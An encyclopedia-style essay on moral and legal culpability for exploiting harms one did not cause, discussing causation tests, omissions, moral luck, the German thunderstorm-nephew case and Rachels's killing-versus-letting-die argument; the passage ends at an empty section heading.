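# Culpability for harms an agent exploits but does not cause

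## What it means to exploit an outcome without causing it

To exploit an outcome is to knowingly use a harm, or the vulnerability it leaves, for one's own ends. The harm may come from a storm, an epidemic, an accident or someone else's crime, and often the exploiter had no part in it. For example, a builder does well after an earthquake, or a shop picks up the customers of a rival that burned down. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about when such an agent is culpable (open to justified blame) and what the blame would be for. Their answers draw on older disputes over causation, omissions (failures to do something one could have done) and luck.

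The following example involves one flood and four people. After a week of rain, the river above a town is high. A farmer opens a sluice to save his fields, knowing that the water will run into the lower streets. A man drowns and forty families lose their homes. A woman on the ridge sees the water leave the channel twenty minutes before it reaches the first house. She has a phone but calls nobody. The next morning, a dealer sells small boats to stranded households at ten times the usual price. A landowner who was abroad all week comes home to find that her building plot on high ground is worth a third more, because buyers now want land that stays dry.

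The question of whether these four "are to blame" gets muddled answers because the phrase can mean more than one thing. A person may be to blame for the harm itself, here the drowning and the ruined houses. Philosophers call this outcome responsibility, which means being morally answerable for an event in the world and not only for one's own conduct or attitude. A person may instead be to blame for exploiting the harm once it had happened. A person may also owe the victims something, whether or not she is to blame for anything.

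Few would dispute that the farmer is to blame for the flood. The dealer clearly isn't, since the water was in the streets before he loaded his truck. If he did wrong, he wronged his customers by the terms he set, and he would have wronged them just as much if the river had flooded on its own. Whether he did wrong is disputed, because his customers wanted the boats and would have had none without him. The landowner has done nothing blameworthy. She did not cause the flood, and she has not exploited it, at least until she knowingly uses her windfall. Some philosophers would still say that an innocent beneficiary can owe a remedial duty, a special duty to help put a bad situation right. The woman on the ridge is the hard case. She is to blame for something, but it is unclear whether she is to blame for the man's death or only for her silence.

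### Cause, responsibility, culpability, liability

The word "responsible" makes this confusion easy because it has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, and *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four he separated: responsibility as the duties of a role, as causing something, as liability, and as having the capacities of a responsible person. People also use the word to mean an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry gives the example of someone who says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine. The speaker means that the United States ought to help, without accusing anyone of having started the war. The landowner could have a responsibility to the flooded families in this sense.

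An agent is causally responsible for an event when the agent's conduct brought it about. An agent is morally responsible for something when the agent's relation to it makes praise or blame appropriate. Culpability is moral responsibility for something bad. Legal liability is exposure to consequences a court can impose, such as damages or prison.

Causation, moral responsibility and culpability can each occur without at least one of the others. A small child who turns the sluice wheel because it squeaks causes the flood but shouldn't be blamed for it. An adult can also cause harm blamelessly, like the person in the encyclopedia entry who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows. If the farmer opens the sluice to keep water out of a hospital, after checking that the lower streets are empty, he is morally responsible for flooding them but may well deserve thanks. If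 a second farmer upstream tries to open his own sluice for the first farmer's original selfish reason and finds it rusted shut, he causes nothing but is still culpable for trying.

In Anglo-American law, a person who fails to prevent a harm is usually not liable for it, even if acting would have prevented it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* entry lists three exceptions: status, undertaking, and the causing of peril. A parent has the relevant status towards a child, a paid flood warden has undertaken to give warnings, and someone who put the victim in danger has to help him out of it. The woman on the ridge fits none of these exceptions, so she could be seriously culpable and still owe no damages.

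Liability without culpability is also possible. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm without being at fault, as the owner of a reservoir might when it bursts despite every precaution. Negligence lies in between. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me?*, describes it as causing harm by taking less care than one should have. It is a ground for civil liability and, in fewer cases, for criminal liability, where courts often require gross carelessness.

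### The but-for test, and why omissions break it

Lawyers in this tradition divide causation into "cause in fact", which is supposed to be the factual part, and "proximate cause", a looser set of doctrines for excluding causes that are too remote or too freakish to count. The usual test for cause in fact is whether the victim would have been harmed as she was but for the defendant's action. If she would not have been, the action counts as a cause.

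The test is appealing because it shows whether someone made a difference, which seems to matter when people assign blame. It also sorts three of the four people in the flood correctly. The lower streets would have stayed dry if the farmer had left the sluice shut, but the flood would have been the same without the dealer or the landowner.

But far too many things count as causes if a cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened. In an American case, *Denny v. New York Central*, a railway culpably delayed a train, and a flood hit it much later, far down the line. The damage would not have happened without the delay, yet it seems wrong to call the delay its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal causation lists timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity as conditions that were both probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada.

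Omissions make this much worse. If the woman on the ridge had phoned the town, the man would have got out, so her silence passes the test. So does the silence of everyone else who might have phoned, including a postman who would have seen the river if he had taken a different road that day. The entry points out that, by the same reasoning, the Armada lost because no Martian spaceships came to its aid. *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004) gives a more everyday example, in which someone promises to water a friend's plant, doesn't, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if the promiser had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had.

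The natural repair is to count an omission as a cause only if the person should have acted, or at least knew and could have acted. This gives the right answer about the plant and probably about the ridge. But it uses a moral judgement to identify causes, when the test was supposed to supply a fact on which moral judgement could build. *No Such Thing as Accident* claims, more radically, that nobody can find a person causally responsible without also finding that person morally responsible. The child at the sluice is a good reason not to go that far, though the claim has some force for omissions. Another solution is to deny that omissions are causes at all, since an absence can hardly push anything. Philosophers who say this can still hold the woman responsible. They can argue that an omission is related to an outcome closely enough to support responsibility when the outcome would not have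 occurred without it, even if that relation is not causation.

The test also misses some causes. If two fires merge and either alone would have burned down the house, neither was necessary, so the test implies that neither burned it down. Courts reject this absurd result. This matters for exploiters because their standard defence is that the harm would have happened anyway. The dealer can use that defence because he contributed nothing to the flood, but an arsonist who set one of the two fires can't, because his fire helped burn down the house.

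The counterfactual also has to be true, which is often hard to establish. The man might not have picked up the phone, believed a stranger or left in time. Sartorio describes a bather who watches a child drown and chooses not to attempt a rescue, unaware that sharks would have stopped him. She holds that he is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for the death. The same goes for the woman if the phone lines were down and she did not know it. Her choice would be just as bad, but she could not have prevented the harm.

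### The causal requirement

Many philosophers accept a principle called the causal requirement here: an agent is responsible for an outcome only if some act or omission of the agent caused it. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* opens with a simple version, that people seem to be morally responsible only for what they cause. It then discusses a graded version, on which a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her actual causal contribution.

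Sartorio shows that the principle must cover only outcomes, meaning events in the world such as a death, because otherwise it leads to an infinite regress. If it covered everything, a person could be responsible for X only because some act or omission of hers, Y, caused X. For Y to explain her responsibility for X, she must be responsible for Y too. That would require a further act or omission, Z, which caused Y and for which she is also responsible, and so on forever. Restricting the principle to outcomes stops the regress at the agent's own conduct.

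The best reason to believe that people are responsible only for events they cause is that nobody can be responsible for a distant event without some link to it. The only candidates for that link are what a person does and fails to do, and those seem to connect the person to the event only by causing it. People also reason this way in practice. In Sartorio's example, a sniper and another person fire at the same man at the same moment, and the autopsy shows that only the sniper's bullet hit him. Everyone stops holding the other shooter responsible for the death but still holds him responsible for trying to kill the man.

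Under this requirement, neither the dealer nor the landowner is culpable for the drowning. The dealer can still be culpable for what he did to his customers, because his pricing is his own conduct. Whether the requirement rules out the culpability of the woman on the ridge for the drowning depends on whether her silence was a cause of it. Sartorio herself rejects the requirement, based on a case in which two workers let a chemical plant explode.

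### Quality of will, and luck

A rival way to think about blame starts from the agent's mind. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that resentment responds to the quality of other people's wills, the regard or disregard for others that their conduct expresses. An injury done by accident hurts as much as the same injury done in contempt, but people resent the contemptuous one far more. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* sets out a recent version by Michael McKenna, in which quality of will depends mainly on what the agent believed would happen, what she wanted to happen and what she intended. This fits well with how excuses work, since "He hit you because he tripped" excuses him by showing that he had no disregard for you.

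An agent can have any of those beliefs, desires and intentions without having caused anything. Suppose the dealer had spent the spring hoping for a flood and was delighted to hear of the drowning, while the farmer dreaded hurting anyone and opened the sluice in a panic about his crop. It is not obvious that the farmer has the worse will. People seem to judge this way at least some of the time, since *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* cites evidence that people blame agents for bad outcomes they wanted but did not cause. A defender of the farmer's greater guilt can answer that wishing takes little commitment. The farmer risked other people's lives to save his crop, whereas the dealer, for all his hoping, might never have opened the sluice himself.

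The two approaches conflict in the problem of moral luck, the dependence of blame or credit on factors outside the agent's control. Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, imagines two assassins, Marry and Harry, who each take aim at a man called Fred with the same plan and the same intention. Marry's bullet kills him, but Harry's hits a passing bird, which neither assassin controlled, and Fred is unharmed. Most people want to say that Marry has done something worse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out a principle that most people also accept, that two agents should not receive different moral assessments if the only other differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.

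One response, which Rolffs attributes to Michael Zimmerman, is to separate what a person is to blame for from how much blame she deserves. On this view, Marry and Harry are equally blameworthy, though only Marry is to blame for a death. Andrew Khoury goes further and holds that people are responsible only for what they will, so even Marry isn't responsible for Fred's death. Khoury's view keeps blame from depending on luck in results, but it has a serious drawback, since it implies that nobody, including the farmer, has ever been responsible for a flood.

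Rolffs objects that responsibility for outcomes explains things that inner guilt cannot. Marry ought to turn herself in for murder and pay for Fred's funeral, but Harry has neither duty. Responsibility for outcomes also matters to victims. A man whose house has burned down will want to know whether the fire was a calamity, an accident or somebody's bad deed, because the answer affects his claim to compensation and whether he should see himself as a crime victim. So Rolffs keeps both an internal responsibility for willings, which luck in results cannot affect, and an external responsibility for actions and outcomes, which it can.

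We need something like this separation to describe the flood case. A gloating dealer could deserve as much blame as the farmer, or more, without being to blame for any of the ruined houses. Luck affects him in a different way, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called circumstantial luck. He had the chance to overcharge his neighbours only because the river rose. An equally greedy dealer in the next valley, where the streets stayed dry, sold his boats at the list price and did nothing wrong. The duties that Rolffs describes belong to people who are responsible for the outcome, so if the landowner owes anything, it must be for some other reason.

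Five features differ between the people in the flood, and they vary independently of one another.

| | Contribution to the event | Power to prevent it | Intention or desire | Dealings with the victims | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Opened the sluice | Could have left it shut | Foresaw the flood, wanted his fields dry | None | A saved crop |
| Woman on the ridge | None, unless silence counts | A phone and twenty minutes | Unknown | None | None |
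| Dealer | None | None | Wanted the sales, perhaps the flood too | Sold to them at ten times the price | His profit |
| Landowner | None | None | None | None | A third on her plot |

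## The nephew who sends his uncle into a thunderstorm

A nephew who stands to inherit his uncle's fortune wants it soon. During a thunderstorm he persuades his uncle to walk in the woods, hoping that lightning will kill him, and it does. German criminal lawyers have argued about versions of this case since 1865. A nephew who wants his uncle's fortune is still the first example Cancio Meliá (2007) uses to introduce the theory of imputation, the part of criminal law concerned with when a result counts as someone's doing.

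The uncle would have been safe at home if the nephew had kept quiet, so the nephew passes the but-for test. Unlike the farmer at the sluice, he also wanted the death and acted to bring it about. Most lawyers would acquit him even though intentionally causing a death looks like murder, but they have found it hard to agree on why.

### An enemy in the woods

Schroeder (2009), in *Der Blitz als Mordinstrument* ("Lightning as a Murder Weapon"), traces the case to Hugo Böhlau, a professor at Rostock. In this first version, which had no nephew or fortune, a man takes his enemy for a walk in a wood during a violent storm. Böhlau wanted to support a colleague's argument that a person whose spring-gun kills a thief should go unpunished. He borrowed the Roman lawyers' distinction between killing someone and merely furnishing a cause of death. Böhlau thought that a man who puts his enemy next to a possible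 cause of death kills him only if he also joins the two together, which he can do only where the result follows with some regularity.

Böhlau defined regularities broadly enough to include conventions and personal habits. In his view, a host who serves a friend poisoned lemonade kills him, because guests conventionally drink what their host gives them. Someone who opens a cellar door in a dark hallway also kills if he relies on the victim's habit of coming home late at night. But lightning follows no rule that the man in the wood could use. Böhlau accepted that the man could intend his enemy's death and denied only that he could bring it about.

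At about the same time, the judge Maximilian von Buri was arguing that every necessary condition of a result is equally a cause of it. On his view the nephew did cause the death, so anyone who wanted to acquit him needed another reason. Some writers denied that he had the intent murder requires, and others said he had no control over the killing.

Supporters of the "adequacy" theory said that conduct legally causes a result only if it is generally apt to produce results of that kind. Greco, in *Richard Honig und die Geschichte der objektiven Zurechnungslehre*, describes how the criminal lawyer Richard Honig attacked this theory in 1930. Under the theory, the verdict might depend on whether people had noticed that storms tended to cross that hill at that time of year and strike there. Honig proposed asking whether a person could have brought the result about on purpose, whatever this person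 actually wanted. Hans Welzel, another criminal lawyer, solved the case in 1939 by saying that such conduct is "socially adequate", meaning that it is part of ordinary social life. In 1970 Claus Roxin argued that the walk creates no legally relevant risk of death, and his answer caught on.

### Objective imputation

Roxin's answer grew into the doctrine of objective imputation. According to Goeckenjan's *Revision der Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung* (2017), this is the prevailing view in German criminal-law writing. Under the doctrine, a court first establishes causation, which Heinrich (2024) describes as a factual matter that natural science can settle. The court then makes a separate value judgement about whether the result counts as the agent's "work".

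The second judgement has two steps. The court first asks whether the agent created a legally disapproved risk. It judges this as an observer would have at the time of the act, because in hindsight every act that ended in a death would look dangerous. If the agent did create such a risk, the court then asks whether that same risk was realised in the result.

The case against the nephew fails at the first step. The law allows people to suggest a walk, even in bad weather, because the chance of death is so small. Leu (2022), in *Kritik der objektiven Zurechnung*, reports that Roxin gave the same answer for a man who recommends a plane trip to a rich uncle, hoping the plane will crash. On this view, the nephew isn't guilty of attempted murder either, because he planned a permitted act.

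Another of Roxin's cases illustrates the second step. A driver runs someone over, and the victim dies in a road accident on the way to hospital. The driver created a serious and forbidden risk, but the death came from the ordinary risk of travelling by car. Roxin acquitted the driver of the death, reasoning that causing a car journey creates no relevant risk. Later writers made the realisation of the risk a separate step. A driver who ran the victim down intending to kill him would still be guilty of attempted murder.

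Roxin also used the idea of risk to answer the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. A manufacturer gave his workers goat hair that he had not disinfected, although the rules required it, and four of them died of anthrax. The prescribed disinfectants might not have killed the bacteria. Roxin thought the manufacturer should be held responsible for the deaths because he had raised the risk above the permitted level, and that only proof that the disinfectants would have been useless would clear him. Other lawyers still dispute this, because it allows a court to blame someone for deaths that he may not have been able to prevent.

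### Hoping for a coincidence and using one

English-speaking lawyers usually reach the same verdict by different reasoning. The best-known account is *Causation in the Law*, which H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré published in 1959 and revised in 1985. They argued that ordinary people and courts already distinguish causes from mere conditions by looking for an abnormal event or a free and deliberate human act. If either comes between someone's conduct and a harm, people normally don't trace the harm back any further.

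Hart and Honoré define a coincidence as a very unlikely conjunction of independent events that matters to us and that nobody contrived. In one of their examples, a man knocks another to the ground, and at that moment a tree falls on the victim and kills him. The attacker caused the bruises but not the death. The victim would not have been lying there without the blow, but the blow had nothing to do with the tree's fall, and victims of assault are no more likely than anyone else to be under a falling tree.

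The verdict changes if the attacker knew that the tree was about to fall and knocked his victim into its path. That would not be a coincidence, because he arranged for the tree to hit the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal causation describes the same exception in Anglo-American law, where a coincidence rules out liability unless the defendant used it to bring about the harm.

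The nephew hoped for lightning, but he did not exploit it by the definition that applies to the boat dealer. To exploit an event, someone has to know, or at least have good reason to believe, that it is coming, and the nephew had no idea where or when lightning would strike. He gambled on it, and began to exploit the death only when he claimed the inheritance.

One difficulty is that the storm was already overhead when the uncle set out. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal causation explains that, on this account, only later events can cut off responsibility. Existing circumstances cannot, however strange, so an attacker who lightly strikes a man with an unusually thin skull is still responsible for his death. The nephew's defenders therefore have to say that the intervening event was the bolt, not the storm. That seems right, but it means that responsibility can depend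 on whether people count the bolt and the storm as separate events.

### Intended consequences and the Model Penal Code

Under an old common-law maxim, by contrast, no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. In *Quinn v Leathem* (1901), in which union officials had set out to damage a butcher's trade, Lord Lindley held that the intention to injure disposed of any question of remoteness. The maxim is attractive because rules about remoteness protect people from answering for consequences that nobody could expect, and a person who was aiming at a consequence hardly needs that protection.

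Taken literally, the maxim makes the nephew a murderer. But in the cases that made it seem plausible, the defendant had a method that might well work, as the union officials did when they put pressure on the butcher's customers. An intention can reasonably make someone answerable for a distant result of events that he started and counted on, but it is much less clear that it can make suggesting a walk count as killing.

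The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drew up in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, has a more careful rule. It starts with the but-for test and, for crimes that require purpose or knowledge, also requires the actual result to be within the defendant's purpose or contemplation. If the result differs from what he had in mind, he can still be liable when the harm is of the same kind and is "not too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a just bearing on his liability. The drafters left judges and juries to decide when a result is too remote or accidental.

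Read closely, this test does not apply to the nephew, although people often cite it as the reason for acquitting him and its words seem to describe him. The drafters wrote the "too remote or accidental" clause for results that depart from the plan, and the uncle died just as the nephew wanted him to, on the walk and by lightning. An American prosecutor could argue that the nephew purposely caused the death, as the Code defines it. The defence would have to rely on another clause, which allows for any further causal requirements that the law imposes, and so would have to return to Hart and Honoré's account of causation. Elsewhere, the Code offers a compromise: a court may reduce or dismiss a charge of attempt if the defendant's conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor he was a public danger.

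### Size of the risk, knowledge and control

Some invented numbers help to separate three possible reasons for the acquittal. Suppose an hour's walk in an ordinary storm carries a one in a million chance of death by lightning, and an hour at home a one in fifty million chance. The nephew has made his uncle's death by lightning fifty times as likely, but he has added less than one in a million to the risk. The legal rule that an act must raise the probability of a harm therefore helps him only if it requires a substantial increase.

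Now suppose the nephew studies lightning, and his instruments on the hill show that a bolt will almost certainly hit a particular oak at about four o'clock. He asks his uncle to wait for him under the oak at four, which gives his uncle a nine in ten chance of dying. Almost everyone would call this murder. Yet the nephew still didn't cause the lightning, and the bolt that kills his uncle could be physically identical to the one in the original case.

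The two cases differ in both the size of the risk and what the nephew knows, so separating these factors requires further cases.

| | True chance of death | Chance the nephew believes in | Likely result under objective imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | No crime |
| Informed nephew | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | Murder |
| Ignorant nephew, hidden danger | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | No crime |
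| Nephew who misreads his instruments | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 in 10 | Attempted murder |

The ignorant nephew sends his uncle to the same oak at the same time, but he picks the place for its view, and nobody could have known about the danger. The risk is enormous and he wants his uncle dead, but he only gets lucky. So the actual size of the risk can't be enough to make someone a killer.

The risk doesn't strictly have to be large either. A nephew might fire a rifle at his uncle from so far away that he has a one in a million chance of hitting him, and hit him. Many people who would acquit the nephew in the storm would convict this one. The usual explanation is that the law lets people propose walks but does not let them shoot at each other, whatever the odds. If that is right, the doctrine's requirement that the risk be disapproved matters at least as much as its requirement that there be a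 risk. A critic could reply that proposing a walk in order to kill someone should be disapproved too. But a court enforcing that rule would punish the nephew for his hopes, since a nephew who didn't want his uncle dead could lawfully say the same words in the same storm.

The informed nephew's knowledge matters because courts must judge the risk from some set of facts. According to Leu, the criminal lawyer Karl Engisch proposed in 1931 to start from the facts the agent knew and add those that a very perceptive person would have recognised at the scene. On this approach, the nephew's private knowledge about the oak counts against him, even though a passer-by would have seen only a man sheltering under a tree. Some writers find it odd that a supposedly objective test should depend on what the agent knew, but a test that ignored this knowledge would make murderers harder to convict the more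 they knew that others didn't.

Control is harder to define. A man who leaves his unconscious victim below the high-water mark has surely killed him, even though he doesn't control the tide. Similarly, the informed nephew doesn't control the lightning, but he does control whether his uncle is where it strikes. If his instruments had predicted a strike at an elm, he would have sent his uncle to the elm. In the ordinary walk, the nephew can't adjust his plan this way, and if the bolt had come down fifty yards away, the uncle would have gone home unharmed. The informed nephew's knowledge lets him adjust his plan to the danger, which makes the death highly probable. This adjustment seems to be the main reason why the death is his doing.

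The cases also differ in what the uncle knows. In the ordinary case, he can hear the thunder as well as his nephew can and decides to go out anyway. Under the oak, he is waiting for someone he trusts and doesn't know the one fact that would make him leave. Exploiting that ignorance is a large part of what the informed nephew does wrong.

### When the plan works by the wrong route

Philosophers of action call a similar problem deviant causal chains. Someone intends a result and the intention leads to it, but by a route so odd that the person does not seem to have brought it about intentionally. In an example Roderick Chisholm gave in the 1960s, another nephew wants to kill his uncle for the inheritance. The thought agitates him so much that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In another example, which Donald Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots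 at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

In Chisholm's example the deviation happens before the nephew has done anything to carry out his plan. In the example with the pigs it happens after the shot. Lawyers mostly deal with the second kind, and they tolerate some deviation. Roxin discussed a killer who throws his victim off a bridge to drown him, but the victim hits a pillar on the way down and dies of a broken neck. Roxin held the killer responsible for the death because throwing someone off a bridge creates that danger too. The example with the pigs is harder. A firearm is dangerous mainly because of its bullets, so a court would have to decide whether a stampede is one of the risks of shooting near animals. The Model Penal Code's phrase "too remote or accidental" is meant for cases like this.

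The thunderstorm is not deviant in this sense, since the uncle dies in exactly the way his nephew had in mind. A match between plan and result therefore isn't enough for responsibility, and the bridge case suggests that a close match isn't necessary either. The nephew is more like someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win, and wins. That person gets what he wanted in the way he wanted, but it would be strange to say that he won intentionally, because he had no way of making his number come up.

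### When somebody else takes over

The nephew hoped that something outside his control would finish what he had started. In *R v Latif* (House of Lords, 1996), a defendant named Shahzad wanted to blame the people who had completed his plan. He had arranged in Pakistan for heroin to go to Britain and handed it to a supposed accomplice, who was an informer. A British customs officer then carried the drugs into the country so that he and his colleagues could catch the traffickers. They arrested Shahzad when he came to London for the heroin.

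The Lords held that Shahzad was not responsible for the importation. Lord Steyn, relying on Hart and Honoré, said that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" relieves the first of responsibility if the second intends to exploit the situation and isn't acting in concert with the first. He compared the customs officers to a thief who steals the heroin and imports it on his own account. But the Lords upheld Shahzad's conviction because the offence also covered attempts, and he had plainly attempted to get heroin into Britain.

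In a simpler case of the same kind from Hart and Honoré, one person drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken, and as the flames are dying another deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down, and Hart and Honoré say the second person caused the fire. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the first person would still have caused it. The second person takes over responsibility only if he knows what he is doing and does it freely, so a child or someone acting under threat normally does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that makes an exception for coincidences adds that the intervening actor must usually be highly culpable. *Latif* fits this condition poorly, since the customs officers were trying to catch criminals. Their free choice and their knowledge of what was in the packages seem to have mattered more.

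Suppose the dealer in the flood example arrives while the water is still confined to one street, and he knocks down a wall to send it into the next street, where he hopes to sell more boats. The second street would have stayed dry if the farmer had never opened the sluice, but under the principle in *Latif* the dealer is responsible for its ruin. The dealer in the original example takes over no responsibility, because he added nothing to the harm. On this principle, an exploiter becomes responsible for an outcome only when his exploitation causes further harm.

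The farmer is less obviously relieved of moral blame for the damage to the second street. Two people can each be fully to blame for one event, as when they plan a murder together, and a farmer who knew that the dealer was waiting by the wall would seem to share the blame for what followed. The legal principle helps courts decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime, but it does not show that blame passes from one person to the next.

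The same principle applies when the second person is the victim. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The victim was an adult who had chosen freely and knew what he was taking. The uncle's choice was also more or less free and informed in the case of the ordinary walk, but not in the case of the oak, because there he lacked the information that mattered.

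### Causal rules or policy

Hart and Honoré thought they were describing what "cause" means in everyday speech and in court. Their critics reply that "but-for" causation, or something close to it, is the only causal part of the law, and that the rest is decisions about who should pay or go to prison. The thunderstorm case gives the critics one of their best arguments. The walk, the tree and the bolt can be the same whether or not the nephew has read his instruments. If causation is a relation between events in the world, it is hard to see how his knowledge could determine whether he caused the death.

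The adequacy theory has a similar weakness. A result's probability depends on the information one starts from, and the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal causation concedes that choosing that starting point is inevitably a matter of policy. A German court took a similar view in a civil case that the University of Texas School of Law publishes in English. An accident had left a man lame, and artillery fire later killed him. The court held that the person responsible for the accident was not liable for the death, even if the man would have escaped the shell with two good legs. It added that adequacy was "not really a question of causation" but of how far liability could fairly extend.

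Critics also complain that the causal vocabulary hides the choice a court is making. Suppose a careless motorist injures a pedestrian and a hospital then treats her badly. A court could ask whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the chain of causation. But it is deciding whether the motorist or the hospital should bear the risk of bad treatment, and it might do better to ask that directly. Even if people pick out abnormal events and deliberate acts when they explain what happened, it does not follow that the law should use the same criteria to assign blame.

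Honoré answered this last point by arguing that if people were responsible for everything that would not have happened without their conduct, a student's success in an examination would belong just as much to her parents, her teachers and her doctor. Limits on attribution let people regard some successes and failures as their own, which he thought important to their sense of who they are. This is a good reason to have limits, but it may not show that they are causal, since it defends them by their benefits.

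A better defence of the causal view starts from how the informed nephew adjusts his plan to the danger. The physical events on the hill may be the same in both cases, but if the lightning had been heading elsewhere, only the informed nephew would have sent his uncle to a different spot. His knowledge helps to explain why the uncle was under that tree, so it is part of the causal story. A critic can accept all of this and still say that the ordinary nephew was also a cause, though a weaker one. The adjustment would then be a good reason to blame the informed nephew more, but it would not show that the ordinary nephew did not cause the death.

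Most German lawyers avoid the dispute by saying openly that imputation is a value judgement. This is more candid, but Leu notes the objection that a test that relies so heavily on value judgements can be made to give almost any answer. *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law* rejects the prevailing German opinion and treats the realisation of a forbidden risk as part of causation.

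If the critics are right, the nephew caused his uncle's death, so the causal requirement would not protect him. His will was also as bad as a murderer's. A moralist could therefore hold him responsible for the death despite his acquittal, while agreeing that courts should not convict such people. He is probably to blame for trying to get his uncle killed but not for the killing, since he had no more control over the lightning than a gambler has over the dice. This has an unpleasant consequence under the German Civil Code, under which a person who intentionally and unlawfully kills the deceased, or tries to, can lose the inheritance. If the walk was neither a killing nor a criminal attempt, the nephew keeps the money.

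## The heir who watches his cousin drown

The nephew did something, however slight, but had no control over the lightning. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) described an heir in the opposite position, who decides whether his cousin lives but does nothing.

The American philosopher James Rachels was writing for doctors. In December 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing while allowing doctors to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. Rachels thought many people accepted this policy because they believed killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and he devised a pair of cases to test that belief.

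Smith will receive a large inheritance if his six-year-old cousin dies. While the child is in the bath, Smith creeps in, drowns him and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way from his own cousin's death and creeps in with the same plan. But as he enters, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is delighted. He stands ready to push the child's head back under, but the child drowns without his having to do so.

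### The argument from a matched pair

Rachels compared two cases that differ in only one feature, so any difference in how bad they are must come from that feature. Smith and Jones have the same motive and aim, and the child dies in both cases, but Smith kills him and Jones lets him die. If killing were worse in itself, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith, and Rachels thought hardly anyone would accept this. He imagined Jones pleading that he only stood there and watched. If letting die were less bad, this plea should count for something, but it seems to count for nothing. Rachels concluded that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die makes no moral difference.

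He also explained that so many people think otherwise because most of the killings they hear about are murders reported in newspapers, while most of the cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors acting out of kindness. They conclude that killing is worse in itself, when it is the murderer's motive that makes these killings worse. Rachels later applied his view to famine in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), where he named it the Equivalence Thesis and admitted that it was radical.

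Jones is an easier case than the woman on the ridge. He knows exactly what is happening, and he could save the child and suffer nothing worse than wet sleeves. In *Agency without Action*, Bonicalzi and De Caro (2022) argue that people are responsible for what follows from a deliberate omission if they could have intervened and should have. Jones clearly meets both conditions. Bonicalzi and De Caro consider narrower tests that require an earlier promise or a role such as parent or nurse, but they think these leave out too many cases, such as a witness who happens to see a murder from her window. Since they also count omissions as causes, they can hold Jones responsible for the death itself as well as for his callousness.

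### Are the two cases really alike?

Winston Nesbitt objected to the comparison in 1995 because Jones, like Smith, was prepared to kill. Readers who think Jones is as bad as Smith may be reacting to this readiness rather than to his letting the child die. Nesbitt proposed a different Jones, who would let a child drown but would never push one under, and thought him less bad than Smith. He argued that someone who is prepared to kill us is a danger to us, whereas someone who is only prepared to let us die is no help when something else endangers us.

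The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports two further objections from Scott Hill. First, Jones could either kill the child or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Second, Hill imagines a man who finds his cousin drowning and kills him, although he need only wait. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Another possible explanation is that a man who kills when he has no need to may seem to enjoy it.

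Frances Kamm thinks others could permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. If she is right, people do see a moral difference between the two men, even if they struggle to say which behaved worse. But her test concerns what each man has to give up to undo the harm, which may not match how bad his conduct was.

### The additive fallacy

Even if Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, the distinction may still matter in other cases. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the practice of generalizing from one pair of cases to all others. This practice assumes that each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to the goodness or badness of an act, so that a factor which matters anywhere must matter everywhere. Kagan asked why the factors should add up instead of multiplying or combining in some other way.

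A made-up rule shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose that saving two lives justifies letting one person die, but that killing someone requires saving a thousand. Smith and Jones save nobody, so neither is justified, and it makes no difference that Smith would have needed to save far more people. Under this rule, the difference between killing and letting die matters only when someone has a reason good enough for letting die but not for killing.

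Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, defended the distinction between killing and letting die for decades. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she imagines rescuers hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the tide. If they hear of one person in danger somewhere else, they may drive on and leave him to die. In another version, he is trapped on the narrow track, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. Most people think they may not do this, even though the rescuers have the same motive in both versions, and in both one person dies and five live.

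In "Life and Death", her review of a book by Rachels in the *London Review of Books*, Foot applied the same reasoning to his own example. Someone may leave one child to drown while hurrying to save several others. But if he held the child under the water as part of a plan to save the others, he would deserve a murder charge.

If Rachels's pair of cases proves that killing is no worse than letting die, Foot's pairs prove equally well that it is sometimes worse. Rachels's defenders would have to find some hidden difference in Foot's cases, and it is not obvious what that would be.

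### Foot, Quinn and Woollard on what Jones did

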